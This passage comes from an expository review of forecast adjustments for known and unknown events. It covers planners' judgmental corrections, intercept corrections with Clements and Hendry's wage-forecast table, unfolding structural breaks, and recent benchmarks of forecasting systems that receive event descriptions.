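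Noise accounts for some of the adjustments that went in the wrong direction. If a promotion adds 10 units and one-step errors have a standard deviation of 10, sales will still be below the unadjusted forecast about 16 per cent of the time. The manufacturers' smaller upward adjustments were in the right direction in 55 per cent of cases, not much better than chance, and their larger ones in 74 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have reliable information, and that small changes are mostly a waste of time. At the pharmaceutical company, 17 review meetings a month took up about 80 person-hours.

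Fildes and colleagues also checked whether planners had expected the right event but on the wrong date. If so, adjustments made one period after a wrong-direction adjustment should rarely have been in the wrong direction too. At the manufacturers, 33 per cent of these later adjustments were in the wrong direction, as were 43 per cent of the upward ones. Poor timing therefore does not explain many of the errors, and moving the step to a later date would not have fixed them.

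Most of these adjustments were not for known steps. Many were for promotions, whose effects are temporary, and none of the four companies kept an effective record of the reasons, so adjustments for announced events cannot be separated from guesses. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people adjusted forecasts without extra information because they saw patterns in noise. In other experiments, adjusting for a specific event was likely to help if the information was reliable and noise did not hide the effect. Correcting for a step with a published date and a calculated size should therefore help more than the average adjustment.

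The large gain from downward adjustments may also reflect poor statistical forecasts. Before planners lowered them, the manufacturers' forecasts were a median of 14 per cent too high, and their mean error was 46.9 per cent, against 41.4 per cent for repeating the last observation. One possible cause is earlier promotions, since a pulse raises the next forecast from a smoothing method. If so, part of the planners' gain came from correcting for old disturbances, which the software could have done itself if someone had entered the promotions.

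### Reading the size from the latest error

When nobody has a good estimate of a step's size, a forecaster can add the latest forecast error to future forecasts. Econometricians call this an intercept correction because it shifts the model's constant term. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) distinguishes "discretionary" corrections, which allow for future events, from "automated" ones, which rely on past errors. Entering an announced step is a discretionary correction, but most published tests are of automated ones.

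Like a level reset, the correction brings one observation's noise into later forecasts. In a model with a constant mean and noise of variance σ², the corrected forecast has an error variance of 2σ². After a jump of D, the uncorrected forecast has an expected squared error of D² + σ², so the correction improves accuracy when D is larger than σ. Averaging the errors from k periods after the jump reduces the error variance to (1 + 1/k)·σ².

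If no step has occurred, the correction doubles the variance with no benefit. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) weights the corrected and uncorrected forecasts according to their recent errors, so that a harmful correction loses influence. A forecaster who knows the date of a step has less need for this weighting, because they can correct only in that period.

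Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested the idea on UK wages, prices and unemployment. Their model pulled wages and prices back towards a long-run relationship estimated on data up to the end of 1979. The relationship appears to have changed in the 1980s, so the model kept forecasting a return to the old one. They forecast up to twelve quarters ahead from each quarter between the end of 1979 and the end of 1992.

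The table shows the results for wages, in per cent. The RMSE columns combine the average error and the standard deviation that Clements and Hendry report.

| Quarters ahead | Average overshoot, uncorrected | Average overshoot, latest error added | RMSE, uncorrected | RMSE, latest error added | RMSE, average of last four errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
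| 8 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the latest error reduced the bias at every horizon, but at eight and twelve quarters the extra variance outweighed the reduction in bias. Adding the average of the last four errors removed slightly less bias but added much less variance, and cut the RMSE by 33 per cent at one quarter and 39 per cent at four.

The variance grew so quickly because the correction entered the forecast every quarter and accumulated, much as if a forecaster using Holt's method had put the whole error into the trend. Clements and Hendry also tried adding the error only in the first quarter, which is closer to a step in the level. The standard deviation at twelve quarters was then 3.8 per cent, against 12.2 per cent for the repeated correction. But the forecasts overshot by an average of 8.7 per cent, because the model pulled them back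 towards the old relationship. Holt's method does not do this, so a step added once to its level stays in the forecasts.

The gain would probably be smaller for Holt's method, which already adjusts to recent data. Clements and Hendry also ran a model that forecast only the changes in each variable, starting from the latest values. It needed no correction and had an RMSE of 1.3 one quarter ahead and 3.2 four quarters ahead, about the same as the best corrected version.

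### Breaks that are still unfolding

A correction based on the latest error is less effective if a step arrives in instalments. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, studied a mean that rises by 1 in total, with 18 per cent of the rise in the first period and 18 per cent of what remains in each later one. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One period into the break, the next forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1176 if the forecaster makes no correction and 0.0420 with an intercept correction. About half of the 0.0420 comes from noise and the other half from the next instalment, which the forecaster cannot infer from past errors. A forecaster who knew the whole schedule would have an expected squared error of about 0.01, all from new noise.

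Castle, Fawcett and Hendry's real example is a known event whose effect was unknown. In 1984 the UK's Banking Act allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and people moved money into them. Models of the demand for money that left out the new interest rate persistently forecast too low. Their model gave the new rate a weight that rose along a learning curve estimated from the data. The weight reached about 0.6 after four quarters and nearly 1 after eight.

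Nobody could estimate the learning curve at the start, and the first estimates, in early 1985, were very unreliable. By the second quarter of 1985, less than a year after the change, the learning curve reduced the RMSE of forecasts for the following quarters by 55 per cent. An intercept correction was more accurate at first, but the learning curve did better after three quarters. Knowing the date and cause of the change helped most once there were enough data to show how quickly people were responding.

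A well-fitting step variable can also make forecasts worse. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted a simple model, in which each month depends on the month before, to monthly UK GDP for a period that included the Covid-19 lockdowns. A program then selected three pulse variables and four step variables to add to the model. The expanded model fitted the lockdown data very well, but its forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were much worse than those of the simple model, which had fitted the same data badly.

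They explain that a shift in the mean can come from a change in how strongly each month depends on the last, which a step variable alone does not capture, even when the date of the shift is known. To address this, they add a second variable, the step variable multiplied by the previous month's value, and the program keeps it only if the data support it. Holt's method has a similar weakness when a price rise changes growth as well as the level, because correcting for the step leaves the trend to adjust on its own.

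Large temporary disturbances also cause problems for forecast corrections. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adds a share of past errors to the average of several forecasts for US-style macroeconomic indicators such as unemployment and consumer prices. When the best share was chosen in hindsight, the correction helped in every period, excluding the Covid quarters. When those quarters were included, the correction carried their huge errors into later forecasts.

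The size of a step can also be estimated from similar earlier events. *postshock* (2026) describes an R package that estimates the effect of a shock from what happened to similar series. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) corrects forecasts of the 2021 inflation surge with the errors that the same type of model would have made in 1978 and early 1979. Both approaches can be used before the first observation after the step, but they depend on choosing a comparable event.

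### Systems that receive information about events

Since 2025, several research groups have tested forecasting systems with and without descriptions of relevant events. *World2TS* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of real events among these tests, linking 1,159 events to 4,179 series on energy, transport, weather, health, finance and cryptocurrencies. An AI agent searched the web for events, software checked the agent's records, and people reviewed the results. Each forecast could use only information available when it was made. In controlled comparisons, adding the events improved accuracy.

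One of their examples resembles the problem of telling steps from pulses. If a health agency changes from daily to weekly reporting, the case counts show gaps and spikes that look like changes in the disease. A forecaster can't identify the cause from the counts alone, but can from the agency's announcement.

In the *fev-bench* results mentioned earlier, adding planned prices, promotions and similar variables removed about 10 per cent of Chronos-2's remaining error, which is the clearest figure for a modern system. This is an average over useful and less useful information. Correcting for a single large step would reduce error much more in the periods just after it, and not at all in ordinary months.

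Other tests choose cases in which the information matters. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) gives a model a description of events in the forecast period, and looks for periods that leading models forecast poorly from history alone. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) generates text for 7 million stretches of data, using a method designed to make the text useful. Both can measure how well a system uses good information, but they will overstate the value of the information a forecaster normally has. *Dr-CiK* (2026) is closer to a forecaster's ordinary work, since the system must first find the relevant facts in a collection of documents.

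Good information does not guarantee a better forecast. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) compares small Llama language models with and without a written description of the circumstances. With the description, the 8-billion-parameter model's errors were 24 to 63 per cent lower across all four groups of results. The 3-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.832 to 0.281 in one group but rose from 0.613 to 1.030 in the group that tested constraints. In that group, the model had the description but estimated the effect of the circumstances wrongly, as did the planners who raised forecasts too far.
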